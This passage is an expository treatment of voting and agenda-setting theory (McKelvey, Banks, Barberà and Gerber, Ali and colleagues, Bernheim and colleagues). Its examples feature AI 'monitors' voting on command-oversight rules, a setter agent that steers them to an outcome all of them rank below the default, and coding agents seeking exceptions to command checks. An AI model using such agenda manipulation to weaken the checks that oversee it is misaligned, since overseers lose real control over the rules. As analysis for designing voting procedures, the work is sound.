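The theorem does not apply if the versions lie on a single line and preferences are single-peaked, if the ideals have Plott's symmetry, or if two of the three monitors are copies with the same ideal. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended Plott's condition to populations large enough to treat as continuous. A point is then unbeaten only if, for any range of directions, the share of voters who want to move in those directions equals the share who want to move in the opposite directions.

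The theorem also assumes that voters support any improvement, however small, and that proposals can be as numerous and as far apart as the chain requires. It proves that a chain exists but does not show whether a group would follow it. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) shows that k votes can move the default at most 2kr further from the centre. For the monitors, this is less than 6 units per vote. If the yolk is small, reaching a distant point takes a long chain that swings back and forth across the space, which random proposals are unlikely to produce.

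A text made of clauses has a finite number of versions, so McKelvey's theorem does not apply to it directly. *The Condorcet set* considers the finite case, for majority voting on logically connected propositions. The result can depend on the order of the votes whenever majority decisions on separate propositions contradict each other. Suppose there are three possible clauses: a human decides on every command, no command waits longer than a minute, and only one human is on duty. If three monitors each support a different pair of clauses, every clause has a majority. But one human may be too slow to handle every command within a minute. The monitors can then adopt only two of the clauses, and which two may depend on which votes they hold first.

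### Why real assemblies look stable

Parliaments and committees rarely keep changing their decisions like this, and Miller agrees that real decisions look predictable. Many people have taken that as a reason to doubt that the theorems matter in practice, but the theorems describe majority voting on its own, and real assemblies add several things that make decisions harder to overturn.

Sometimes an outcome is stable only because the rules restrict what members can propose. Kenneth Shepsle named this a structure-induced equilibrium in 1979. If the monitors may change only one number at a time, (10, 10) is stable, since two of them want 10 minutes and two want 10 commands. Without this restriction, Monitors 2 and 3 would replace it with (14, 14).

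Changing the rule also takes effort, because agents have to draft and read each proposal and may have to reorganise their work if it passes. Suppose each monitor votes against any change that brings the rule less than one unit closer to its ideal. Then no proposal can beat (13, 13). Monitors 1 and 2 are 4.2 and 7.6 units from their ideals, or 11.9 in total before rounding, and this total can never fall below 10, the distance between the two ideals. A proposal can therefore bring the rule less than 2 units closer to their ideals in total, so at least one of them gains less than 1 unit and votes against it. The same holds for the other two pairs.

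Customs against sweeping amendments have a similar effect. In an example from Feld and colleagues, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may move the default more than 6 units. If the default is 10 units from the centre, a single vote can move it only about 0.6 units further out, compared with almost 2 without the limit. At 30 units from the centre, a single vote can move it only 0.2 units further out.

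Finally, the members of an assembly often want similar things. Halving the distances between the monitors' ideals would halve both the yolk's radius and the most that one vote could add to the default's distance from the centre. Feld and colleagues add that the yolk is typically smaller, relative to the spread of ideals, when there are more voters, so large parliaments have an advantage over three monitors.

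AI agents may have similar preferences, especially if they run on the same model, but they can draft and vote on an amendment in seconds. With random challengers, the monitors' four-version rule would change about five times a year at one round a month, and about 26 times an hour at one round a minute.

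## How a fixed order of proposals decides the outcome

A group can end the cycling by voting through a fixed list of proposals and stopping at the end. The result is then final, but it may depend heavily on who wrote the list. Suppose a fourth AI agent, the setter, writes the list for the three monitors. The setter has no vote and ranks the versions W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. The initial default is Z, its least favourite. Ali and colleagues use the same rankings, setter and default as their opening example.

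If the monitors are myopic, the setter can move them from Z to W by proposing Y, X and W in that order. Each proposal passes by two votes to one. Every monitor votes with the majority in two of the three votes, yet all three prefer Z to W. McKelvey's theorem relies on the same method in a space with infinitely many versions.

### Voters who look ahead

This list would not work on sophisticated monitors. They know that W comes last, and that it would beat X but lose to Y or Z. In the second round, with Y as the default, passing X would therefore lead to W. Monitors 2 and 3 prefer Y to W, so they reject X, even though X is Monitor 2's favourite. In the first round, passing Y leads to Y and rejecting it leads to Z, so the same two monitors pass Y. The final outcome is Y, the setter's third choice.

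It does better with the shorter list X, Y. Rejecting X would lead to Y, so the first vote is in effect between X and Y, and Monitors 1 and 2 choose X. Y never takes effect, but Monitor 1 gives up Z because Y is next on the list.

Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, write this backward reasoning as a formula. Let o(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) be the final outcome when x₁ is the default and the other versions come up in the order shown. Then o(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) is whichever of these two outcomes the majority prefers:

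- o(x₂, x₃, …, xₘ), which follows if x₂ passes;
- o(x₁, x₃, …, xₘ), which follows if x₂ fails.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the outcome of any list. The table shows the outcome for each of the six orders in which the other three versions can challenge Z.

| Order of proposals | Outcome with myopic monitors | Outcome with sophisticated monitors |
|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y | Y | X |
| W, Y, X | X | Z |
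| X, W, Y | Y | X |
| X, Y, W | Y | Y |
| Y, W, X | X | Z |
| Y, X, W | W | Y |

The last proposal wins in five of the six orders when the monitors are myopic, and in none when they are sophisticated. Late proposals have an advantage in a myopic group because they have fewer votes to survive. Sophisticated monitors know which proposals are still to come, so they can use earlier votes to set a default that will defeat the last one.

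A quicker way to find the sophisticated outcome follows from one of Barberà and Gerber's lemmas. We list the default and then the proposals in order, and keep the last one. Working leftwards, we keep a version only if it beats every version already kept, and otherwise cross it out. The leftmost version kept is the outcome. For Z, Y, X, W, we keep W, cross out X because W beats it, keep Y because it beats W, and cross out Z because Y beats it, so the outcome is Y. The method also shows that the last proposal can win only if it beats every other version on the list.

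### What no order can achieve

W is missing from the right-hand column of the table, and no list of any length starting from Z would put it there, because Z covers W. One version covers a second if it beats the second and every version that beats the first also beats the second. Z beats W, and Y, the only version that beats Z, also beats W.

Suppose some list starting from Z led to W. By the crossing-out method, W would be the leftmost version kept, so we must have crossed out Z, which means some kept version beats it. That version would have to be Y, and it would be to the right of W. But we keep W only if it beats every version kept to its right, and W loses to Y, so no such list exists.

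Shepsle and Weingast studied the general form of this limit in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (conference paper 1981, journal publication 1984). When the list is fixed and voters are sophisticated, a setter can obtain only versions that the initial default does not cover. Ali and colleagues add that this often restricts the setter severely when the group has many versions to choose from.

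The setter can obtain any target version that the default does not cover, with at most two proposals. If the target beats the default, the setter proposes it alone. If it does not, some third version must beat the default without beating the target, so the setter proposes the target first and the third version second, as in the list X, Y.

The setter's success depends on the initial default because the limit does. If the monitors start from Z, the best outcome the setter can get is X. If they start from X, it can get W with a single proposal. If they start from Y, it can get W with the list W, X, because Monitor 3 gives up its favourite to avoid X, which it likes least.

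The uncovered set, here X, Y and Z, contains every version that no other version covers. It never contains a version that every voter ranks below some other version. If all voters prefer Z to W, then any majority that prefers a third version to Z also prefers it to W, so Z covers W. This protects against adopting W only if Z is the default or on the list. In the case that starts from X, the monitors adopt W because nobody proposes Z. A designer could prevent this by requiring a vote on every version.

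With that requirement, the versions that can win form the Banks set, which *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) characterized exactly. A version belongs to the set if it heads a chain in which each member beats all later ones and no version outside the chain beats every member. X belongs because it heads the chain X, Y, and neither W nor Z beats both. W is excluded because it can head only the chain W, X, and Z beats both. The Banks set always lies within the uncovered set and can be smaller, though the two are the same for the monitors.

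When voters are myopic, the only limit on the outcome is that it must be in the top cycle, the smallest set of versions whose members each beat every version outside it. The monitors' top cycle contains all four versions because the loop runs through W, X, Y and Z. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set each contain only that version.

Barberà and Gerber find that requiring more than a simple majority does not reliably weaken the author of the list. Simple majority rule makes the order irrelevant for more combinations of rankings than any other threshold. When the order does matter, no single threshold is always best. Unanimity is the worst if the author also chooses the starting version, because the author can start with any version that isn't unanimously worse than another, and the voters won't all agree to replace it.

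### Accepting or rejecting one version at a time

Many parliaments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, instead use the successive procedure, also called the Euro-Latin format. Members vote on the versions in order and stop at the first one they accept. If they reject all the others, the last one takes effect. With sophisticated voters, the outcome s(x₁, …, xₘ) is whichever of x₁ and s(x₂, …, xₘ) the majority prefers.

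If the list is W, X, Y, Z, the monitors' rankings imply that Y wins when only Y and Z are left. When X, Y and Z are left, the monitors accept X because they prefer it to Y. The first vote is therefore between W and X, and Monitors 1 and 3 accept W. Barberà and Gerber use this case, with different letters, to show how the two procedures differ. Under the amendment procedure, sophisticated voters never choose W if Z is on the list. They choose it here because the successive procedure ends before Z comes to a vote.

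The problem occurs even when monitors don't look ahead. Suppose each monitor accepts a version if it prefers that version to everything still to come. The list Z, Y, W, X still produces W, because Z and Y each get only one vote and W then beats X.

Nicholas Miller showed in 1977 that, in general, the successive procedure with sophisticated voters can produce any version in the top cycle. Barberà and Gerber prove that this procedure always gives whoever writes the list at least as much choice over the outcome as the amendment procedure does, whatever majority the rules require. A designer who must let one agent write a fixed list therefore has good reason to prefer the amendment procedure.

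Legislatures often mix the two. According to Horan, when the US Congress considers two incompatible amendments to a bill, members vote on the first, take up the second only if the first fails, and then choose between the resulting bill and the existing law. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, argue that the order of votes has more influence across the full range of common parliamentary formats than the theory of the amendment procedure suggests, even with strategic voters. Software that lets agents bundle, split or substitute amendments could also give the order more influence, so the limits above hold only if the software follows the amendment procedure strictly.

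### How hard it is to find a winning order

Even with many voters and versions, the author of a list can feasibly find a winning order, if one exists, when voters are myopic and their rankings are known. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives methods for both procedures that find such an order, or establish that there is none, in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

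One simple way to order the versions for the amendment procedure is to count the steps in the shortest chain of majority wins from the version the author wants to each of the others, and put the versions with the longest chains first. W beats X, X beats Y, and Y beats Z, so if the author wants W, the order is Z, Y, X, W, which is the setter's list for myopic monitors.

The problem becomes harder when parts of the voters' rankings are missing. Bredereck and colleagues prove that deciding whether a version could still win is then NP-hard under both the amendment and successive procedures, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Deciding whether a version is certain to win is similarly hard under the amendment procedure but remains easy under the successive procedure.

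They also tested real voting data and found that changing the order could rarely make a chosen version win. A group of voters trying to change the result by misreporting their preferences needed, on average, more than half of the votes. These results are more reassuring than any proof that manipulation is difficult, but they probably reflect how rarely those data contained cycles. A committee whose members have conflicting instructions may have more cycles and so be easier to manipulate.

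A person who cannot change the order may still be able to change what is on the list or who votes. Under the order W, Y, X, myopic monitors adopt X, but they adopt Y if someone removes X. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) studies how hard such interventions are to plan. A computer can quickly work out which versions to add or remove under the amendment procedure, but this is hard in the worst case under the successive procedure. Making a chosen version win by adding or removing voters is hard under both.

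This difficulty does not protect a committee as small as three monitors choosing among four versions. Yang shows that all the problems become manageable when there are few versions, and that the problems of adding or removing voters are also manageable when there are few voters. A setter facing default Z has six complete orders to try, and even with ten versions it would have only 362,880, which software can check quickly. Without knowing how the monitors rank the four versions, it could still test each of the six orders against all 13,824 possible combinations of rankings. It would then know how often each order succeeds, but not which combination it faces. Keeping their rankings private may therefore protect the monitors better than computational difficulty does.

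### When the agents write the list together

Agents could also draw up the list themselves before voting begins. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, model this without specifying who can propose at each point. Any agent can add a version to the list, and each expects the others to respond with further additions. The list is complete when no agent would gain from any of the longer lists that could follow. Miller, Grofman and Feld had earlier used a simpler test in *Cycle avoiding trajectories*. Dutta and colleagues comment that this test treats each addition as if it were the last.

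In the main case, the group votes on the list in reverse. It first chooses between the newest proposal and the one before it, then compares each winner with the next older proposal, ending with the initial default. With sophisticated voters, the possible outcomes are exactly those of complete lists, so agents gain nothing by keeping a list short. If there is a Condorcet winner, the group always adopts it.

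For the monitors, the only possible outcome under this arrangement is Y. The winner of the earlier votes must face the initial default, Z, in the final vote, and only Y can beat Z. If Y is not yet on the list, Monitors 2 and 3 both want to add it. They can then vote it through every round, and Monitor 1 cannot stop them by adding X or W. The order of proposals no longer matters, and the setter could do no better than Y even if it wrote the list. Holding Z back for the final vote removes the advantage the setter had with the list X, Y.

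Dutta and colleagues find the same effect in a model of public spending. Three legislators each want a project for their own district, all districts share the costs, and the default is to build nothing. All eight possible combinations of projects are in the top cycle, and seven are in the uncovered set. But if each legislator would rather build all three projects than none, the model predicts only one outcome, building the two cheapest. Only combinations of two or three projects beat the default, and among these the cheapest pair beats all the others.

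The model is much less informative about the list's length. *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*, a study of which issues reach a vote, proves that, under the amendment procedure, a list of almost any length can be the only equilibrium for some set of preferences.

Planning ahead when writing the list of proposals does not make up for failing to look ahead when voting. Dutta and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified account of a US school-funding bill from the 1950s. A majority of the House of Representatives preferred the bill to no funding. Representative Powell then proposed an amendment to deny money to segregated schools. A majority preferred the amended bill to the original, but a different majority preferred no funding to the amended bill. If members vote myopically, the amendment passes and the bill then fails. Members whose first choice was the amended bill could have saved the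 funding by voting against the amendment.

In another of their examples, three myopic voters choose among six versions. They can end up with a version that all three rank below another on the list, even though everyone who added to the list foresaw how the votes would go.

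## How a limit on rounds can make the starting point irrelevant

No fixed list could take the monitors from Z to W, because they could see which proposals were coming. Suppose the setter instead chooses each proposal in real time, and everyone knows that there will be exactly T rounds. The setter can no longer commit to a later proposal, as it did with the list X, Y. Ali and colleagues prove that if T is at least three, the setter still gets W, its favourite, from any initial default, including Z, which all three monitors prefer to W.

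Ali and colleagues model one setter and an odd number of sophisticated voters. They assume that nobody is indifferent between two versions, that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and that each agent votes as if its own vote decided the result. Without the last assumption, all three monitors could vote for a version they dislike because none of them could stop it alone.

### The favourite-improvement map

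The favourite-improvement map φ takes each version p to the setter's favourite among p and the versions that beat p. If p is the default in the last round, the outcome is φ(p), because the setter can either keep p or replace it with a version that beats it.

The setter ranks the versions W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst. Only Y beats Z, so φ(Z) = Y, and only X beats Y, so φ(Y) = X. Both W and Z beat X, and the setter prefers W, so φ(X) = W. Y and Z beat W, but the setter prefers W to both, so φ(W) = W.

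With more rounds, the outcome is the result of applying the map once for each round.

| Initial default | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 or more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | W | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| Z | Y | X | W |

With one or two rounds, the outcome still depends on where the process began. From three rounds on, it is always W.

### Why each round applies the map once

The proof works backwards from the last round. We have just seen that one round takes any default p to φ(p). Now suppose that T − 1 rounds take every default p to φᵀ⁻¹(p), where φᵀ⁻¹ means φ applied T − 1 times, and consider T rounds starting from x₀.

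1. If the first proposal fails, the default is still x₀ and T − 1 rounds remain. The outcome is then φᵀ⁻¹(x₀), which we can call r.
2. If a proposal y passes, the outcome is φᵀ⁻¹(y). Sophisticated voters compare this with r, so a proposal that would change the outcome passes only if a majority prefers the new outcome to r.
3. The setter can therefore end up only with r or with a version that beats r. Its favourite among these is φ(r), which is the same as φᵀ(x₀), so it cannot do better than that.
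4. It can get exactly that by proposing φ(x₀), because the remaining T − 1 rounds turn φ(x₀) into φᵀ(x₀).

The claim is true for one round, and if it is true for T − 1 rounds it is also true for T, so it holds for any number of rounds.

The setter can get this result by proposing its favourite improvement on the current default in each round, as if no more votes were coming. The same proposals would pass if the monitors were myopic, though for different reasons.

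### How the monitors vote themselves from Z to W

With three rounds and Z as the initial default, the setter proposes Y, then X, then W. If the monitors reject Y, two rounds remain and the outcome is X. If they pass it, the outcome is W. The vote on Y is therefore a choice between W and X, and Monitors 1 and 3 prefer W.

The monitors face the same choice in the next two rounds, so Monitors 1 and 3 pass all three proposals and Monitor 2 opposes them all. Monitor 1 votes to replace its favourite version, Z, with its least favourite, Y. Monitor 3 then votes to replace its favourite, Y, with its least favourite, X.

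The setter could also propose W in the first round. Once adopted, W would stay, because the setter would not want to change it. Rejecting it would lead to X, so Monitors 1 and 3 would vote for W. W would defeat Z by two votes to one, and anyone reading the record might conclude that most monitors prefer W, although none of them does.

A direct jump like this works only if the setter has no reason to amend the version again. With two rounds, the outcome from Z is X, but the setter has to propose Y first and X second. If the setter proposed X first and it passed, the setter would use the last round to replace it with W. If X failed, the last round would produce Y. Monitors 2 and 3 prefer Y to W, so they would reject X.

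All three monitors would be better off if they rejected every proposal and kept Z. But this plan fails in the last round, when Monitors 2 and 3 would both rather pass Y. Monitor 1 can foresee this, so it has no reason to reject proposals in earlier rounds. A binding promise to vote together could change the result, but Ali and colleagues leave the effect of such voting blocs to future work.

The monitors could not solve the problem by voting on the number of rounds either. Starting from Z, a limit of zero, one, two or three rounds leads to Z, Y, X or W respectively, so whoever sets the limit chooses the outcome. Each monitor therefore ranks the limits as it ranks the versions they lead to, and the majority's preferences over limits form the same cycle.

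### Which problems the setter can control

Ali and colleagues call a version p improvable if both the setter and a majority of voters prefer some other version to it, which means that φ(p) differs from p. A voting problem is manipulable if every version except the setter's favourite is improvable. The monitors' problem is manipulable because W improves on X, X on Y, and Y on Z.

Their first theorem covers any finite number of versions, N. With at least N − 1 rounds, the setter gets its favourite version from every initial default if and only if the problem is manipulable.

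Each application of the map either moves to a version the setter likes better or stops at an unimprovable one. The setter's ranking has only N − 1 steps from bottom to top, so after N − 1 rounds the process must have stopped. In a manipulable problem it can stop only at the setter's favourite, so manipulability is sufficient. It is also necessary, because if some other version is unimprovable, a process that starts there stays there, however many rounds follow.

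When a single setter makes every proposal, the setter's favourite is always unimprovable, because the setter prefers nothing to it. A process that starts there therefore ends there. So if the outcome is the same from every starting point, it must be the setter's favourite.

Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler's finding that chairs of US congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy. This is consistent with the theorem but weak evidence for it, since chairs may also have more experience, more staff or better contacts than other members.

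### When the start still matters

A small change in the monitors' preferences can make the starting point matter again. Suppose Monitor 1 swaps its two middle versions, so that it ranks them Z, X, W, Y. This changes only one of the six head-to-head votes, and X now beats W by two votes to one. X is then unimprovable, because only Z beats it and the setter prefers X to Z. With two or more rounds, starting from X, Y or Z leads to X, but starting from W leads to W. Adding rounds never removes this difference, so a limit alone does not guarantee that the starting point is irrelevant.

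Ali and colleagues give another counterexample, in which X beats both W and Z, W beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats W. Starting from Z, one round leads to X, the setter's favourite among the versions that would pass. The setter prefers only W to X, but W loses to X. In a longer process, the monitors know that rejecting a proposal would still lead to X, so they reject anything that would lead to W, and the outcome is X whatever the number of rounds.

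In this case the setter would do better with a fixed list of proposals. If it could commit to proposing W and then Y, the monitors would pass W, because rejecting it would lead to Y. W would then survive the vote against Y. Without that commitment, the threat to propose Y is not credible, because the monitors know the setter would rather propose X if W failed.

The procedures differ in which chains of majority wins the setter can use. If it could commit in advance to a proposal for every default that might arise, it could reach any version at the end of a chain that starts from the initial default. A fixed list limits it to chains of one or two wins. Under real-time proposing, the chain can have as many wins as there are rounds, but each new version must be the setter's favourite improvement on the one before. The chain from Z through Y and X to W meets this condition, but its three wins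 are too many for a fixed list.

### Whether passing a proposal ends the process

With a fixed list, the outcome can depend on whether the group uses the amendment procedure or the successive procedure. Ali and colleagues show that with real-time proposing, both procedures produce the same outcome, φᵀ(x₀).

Suppose the monitors start from Z with three rounds, and accepting any proposal ends the process. The setter can offer W in the first round. If the monitors refuse, the remaining two rounds lead to X, so Monitors 1 and 3 accept W, as they did before.

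This equivalence depends on the rules letting the setter, at any given point, propose all versions as final, all versions as open to further amendment, or both. Suppose the software allowed W, Y and Z only as final proposals and X only as an amendable one. Starting from Z, the outcome would then be Y, the setter's third choice instead of its first, however many rounds there were. This is because the setter would follow X with W if X passed, and Monitors 2 and 3 prefer Y to W.

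### How common manipulable problems are

With a finite list of versions, manipulable and non-manipulable problems are both common. Three monitors can rank four versions in 13,824 ways, and 3,678 of these combinations, or 27 per cent, give a manipulable problem for a setter that ranks them W, X, Y, Z. In 3,072 of those 3,678, W is a Condorcet winner, so the setter could get it in a single round without exploiting a cycle. The other 606, or 4 per cent of all combinations, resemble the original example, in which the setter gets W even though some other version beats it, so this surprising result would be rare if the monitors ranked four versions at random.

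If versions instead differ by degrees along a single line, and each agent prefers versions closer to its ideal, then every version between the setter's ideal and the middle voter's ideal is unimprovable. This is because the setter and a majority want to move in opposite directions. The problem is then manipulable only if the setter and the middle voter have the same ideal.

*Online Appendix to “Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature”*, by Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, shows that in two dimensions the problem is never manipulable if the setter's ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideals. In the earlier example of a rule on waiting minutes and commands per hour, the monitors' ideals were (10, 10), (20, 10) and (10, 20). Suppose the setter's ideal is (2, 2) and the default is (6, 6), halfway between the setter's ideal and Monitor 1's, so that no proposal can bring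 the rule closer to both. Monitors 2 and 3 could outvote Monitor 1, but any change they both liked would move the rule further from the setter's ideal. The rule therefore stays at (6, 6).

The same is true of every other point on the line between the setter's ideal and Monitor 1's. These points are a tiny share of all possible versions, but a process that starts elsewhere can reach the line and go no further.

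If voters judge by straight-line distance, the problem is almost always manipulable with three or more dimensions. In three dimensions, it is enough that no four ideals, including the setter's, lie in one plane. Suppose the rule also states how many days to keep the logs. The setter and Monitor 1 want 30 days, while Monitors 2 and 3 want 20. The default is now (6, 6, 30), which already has the number of days the setter wants.

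The setter can now propose (5, 5, 27). It gives up three days of storage in return for limits that are one minute and one command lower, which reduces the rule's distance from its ideal from 5.7 to 5.2 units. Monitors 2 and 3 dislike the lower limits but gain more from the shorter storage, so their distance falls from 17.7 to 17.3 units and they vote for the proposal. With enough additional rounds, the setter can bring all three numbers as close to its ideal as it likes, including the 30 days it had just given up. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter can benefit from reopening a settled issue and bundling it with the one under discussion.

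Three dimensions are enough because small sideways moves, at right angles to the direction of the setter's ideal, barely change the setter's distance from that ideal. In two dimensions, these moves lie along a line, and the default may already be the middle voter's favourite point on that line. In three dimensions, they fill a plane. A point in a plane is unbeaten only if the ideals have the rare symmetry that Plott described, so a majority nearly always prefers some sideways move. The setter can propose that move with a slight tilt towards its own ideal, and both the setter and the majority gain.

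The setter can bring the outcome close to its own ideal even when the voters' ideals lie close together and far from the setter's, with the initial default among them. With a fixed list, it could reach only versions near the initial default. Exact agreement does protect voters. If two of the three monitors share an ideal, every majority includes at least one of them, so every point on the line between that ideal and the setter's is unimprovable.

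### How many rounds are enough

The number of rounds in the first theorem, N − 1, can be very large. A text with 20 optional clauses has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions, so the theorem requires 1,048,575 rounds, which would take about two years at one vote a minute. The setter needs that many only in the worst case, when it starts from its least favourite version and each improvement moves it up just one place in its ranking. The monitors' problem has this form, so it takes the full three rounds.

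Ali and colleagues also prove an approximate result for problems in which the versions form a fine grid in a continuous space. Suppose the problem is manipulable in the continuous space, and let Δ be the difference between the setter's best and worst payoffs. For any shortfall δ that the setter will tolerate, there is a positive amount η such that whenever the setter is at least δ short of its best payoff, some other version would give both the setter and a majority of voters at least η more. On a fine enough grid, a gain of at least η/2 is still available. The setter must therefore be within δ of its best payoff after 2Δ/η rounds, rounded up.

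If Δ is 100 and η is 5, for example, 40 rounds are enough, whether the rule sets waiting times to the nearest second or the nearest millisecond. But η can be very small if the voters' ideals are close to an arrangement that is not manipulable. If two monitors are almost but not exactly alike, the setter may be able to make only tiny improvements and so need a great many rounds.

This result doesn't cover the text with 20 clauses, because a new clause adds another way versions can differ, while a finer grid adds versions between existing ones. For texts made of optional clauses, the only general guarantee is still N − 1 rounds, and it holds only if the problem is manipulable.

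### Three rounds when the setter can move resources

The setter needs far fewer rounds when the agents are dividing something valuable. Ali and colleagues define a distribution problem by two conditions. The first, scarcity, is that if an agent has less than its best possible payoff, either another agent has more than its minimum or a different version would make everyone better off. The second, transferability, is that if an agent has more than its minimum, some version takes part of this surplus and makes everyone else better off. Every distribution problem is manipulable, because the setter can always take from one voter and share the gains with the others.

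Suppose the monitors and the setter are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and each cares only about its own share. In each round, the setter proposes to take everything from the monitor with the most hours.

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial default | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

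If the monitors rejected the first proposal, the setter could still take everything from Monitors 1 and 2 in the two remaining rounds. Those two monitors end up with nothing either way, so they have no reason to oppose the proposal.

But they have no reason to support it either, and the result depends on how they vote when indifferent. Ali and colleagues require each voter to treat the same tie the same way in every round. They show what can happen without this requirement. If indifferent monitors support the setter in the last two rounds but vote for the default in all earlier ones, Monitor 3 keeps its 25 hours however long the process lasts.

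If voters are consistent in this way, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule, however many voters there are. More generally, if a proposal needs q votes out of n and q is less than n, the setter needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. This is because it can do without n − q votes in each round, so it can take everything from that many voters at a time. The setter can still finish in three rounds if a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, but it needs nine rounds if a proposal needs eight votes out of nine.

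Any decision becomes a distribution problem if the agents can transfer something they all value to one another. A setter that could attach transfers of computing time to its proposals could therefore make the choice among W, X, Y and Z manipulable, even with the changed ranking that made X unimprovable. Its favourite outcome would then include both a rule and transfers that give the setter all the gains. It would not have to give the monitors any computing time in the end, because being able to propose such transfers is enough to make the choice manipulable.

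## What changes when several agents propose

In many groups the voters take turns making proposals instead of leaving them all to one setter. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo modelled this arrangement in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (2002), then revised and extended the results in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (2004, published in *Econometrica* in 2006). In their model every agent votes, including the proposer, and knows from the outset how many rounds there will be and who will propose in each. The other assumptions match those of the single-setter model.

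### How each round narrows the possible outcomes

Suppose each of the three monitors proposes once and Monitor 3, which ranks the versions Y, Z, W, X, goes last. In the last round, Monitor 3 can keep the default or replace it with a version that beats it.

| Default before the last round | Versions that beat it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| W | Y, Z | Y |
| X | W, Z | Z |
| Y | X | Y |
| Z | Y | Y |

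Only Y and Z can be the final outcome, so in the earlier rounds the monitors are choosing between the two, whichever versions they formally vote on. A default of W, Y or Z leads to Y, and no majority prefers Z to Y. A default of X leads to Z, but Monitor 2 prefers Y and has a turn before the last round. It can propose Y, which passes with its own vote and Monitor 3's. The outcome is therefore Y from every initial default.

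Y is Monitor 3's favourite. Likewise, the outcome is always Z if Monitor 1 goes last and always X if Monitor 2 does, whatever the order of the other two. W can no longer win, because all three monitors prefer Z to W. If W were about to win, the last proposer would propose Z, and Z would pass. Bernheim and colleagues prove in general that no other version is better for every agent than the outcome.

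The general method works backwards in the same way. Let F_t be the set of versions that could still be the final outcome when round t begins, counting every default that might be in force. The proposer in round t picks its favourite among the version that would result if its proposal failed and the versions in F_{t+1} that beat that version. Each F_t therefore lies inside F_{t+1}.

If no version in F_{t+1} beats all the others in it, F_t is strictly smaller than F_{t+1}, because F_t cannot contain the proposer's least favourite member of F_{t+1}. The proposer never moves to that version, and if the process would otherwise end there, the proposer can replace it with a version that beats it.

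### A Condorcet winner wins from every start

Bernheim and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, the group adopts it from any initial default when either the proposers make up a majority of the group or at least one proposer likes the Condorcet winner best.

The proof has two steps. First, once a Condorcet winner is the default or is proposed, it will be the final outcome. This is clear in the last round. In an earlier round, if the Condorcet winner would survive all the later rounds as the default, agents are in effect voting between it and some other final outcome, and a majority prefers it. Second, suppose another version would be the final outcome. A majority would prefer the Condorcet winner to that version. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if a majority of agents have a turn to propose, at least one of them would gain by proposing the Condorcet winner.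 A proposer that likes the Condorcet winner best would also gain by proposing it.

In an earlier example, the monitors judged versions only by strictness, which made Z the Condorcet winner. If the default is Y and Monitor 3 makes the only proposal, Monitor 3 keeps Y, its favourite. If Monitor 2 also has a turn, before or after Monitor 3, the outcome is Z, although Z is neither monitor's favourite.

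The theorem also implies that in a group without a Condorcet winner, each round, counting back from the end, removes at least one possible outcome until one remaining version beats all the others that remain. With n versions, this takes at most n − 2 rounds, because when two versions are left, one must beat the other. If a majority of agents have proposed before those rounds begin, the final outcome doesn't depend on the initial default.

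When a majority of agents propose, the starting version never affects the outcome after enough rounds. This guarantee is stronger than a single setter can give, since a single setter can get stuck at a version it can't improve. For three monitors and four versions, four rounds are enough if different monitors propose in the first two. But for a text with 20 optional clauses, the guarantee again requires more than a million rounds.

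### Five agents that each want an exception

The outcome can be unfair even when it does not depend on the starting point, as the monitors' example suggests. The last proposer can do even better when each agent wants something for itself at the others' expense. Bernheim and colleagues consider legislators who each want a project for their own district. AI agents could be in the same position if each wanted its own exception to shared rules.

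Suppose five coding agents must submit all their commands for checking, and each wants an exception for the kind of command it uses most. An exception saves its owner 60 minutes a day but makes the remaining checks more complicated for every agent, including the owner. Agent 1's exception adds 6 minutes a day to each agent's checks, Agent 2's adds 9, Agent 3's adds 11, Agent 4's adds 12 and Agent 5's adds 13. A version is a list of exceptions, so there are 2⁵ = 32 versions. Agent 5 proposes last, and the table gives its best proposal for some of the defaults it might face.

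| Exceptions in the default | Agent 5's proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |

Agent 5 always gets its own exception into the final list and never includes more than two others, because it needs only two other votes. The 32 defaults can lead to only six final lists.

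Of these six lists, the one with only Agent 5's exception beats each of the others. Any other list leaves at least two agents without an exception. Other agents' exceptions are a burden to these agents, so they prefer the list that burdens them least, which is the one with only Agent 5's exception. Agent 5 prefers it too, and together they form a majority. This list is therefore a Condorcet winner among the outcomes that can survive the last round, and the earlier theorem applies to the rounds before it. If at least three other agents have a turn, or if Agent 5 also has an earlier turn, the final list contains only Agent 5's exception, whatever the initial default.

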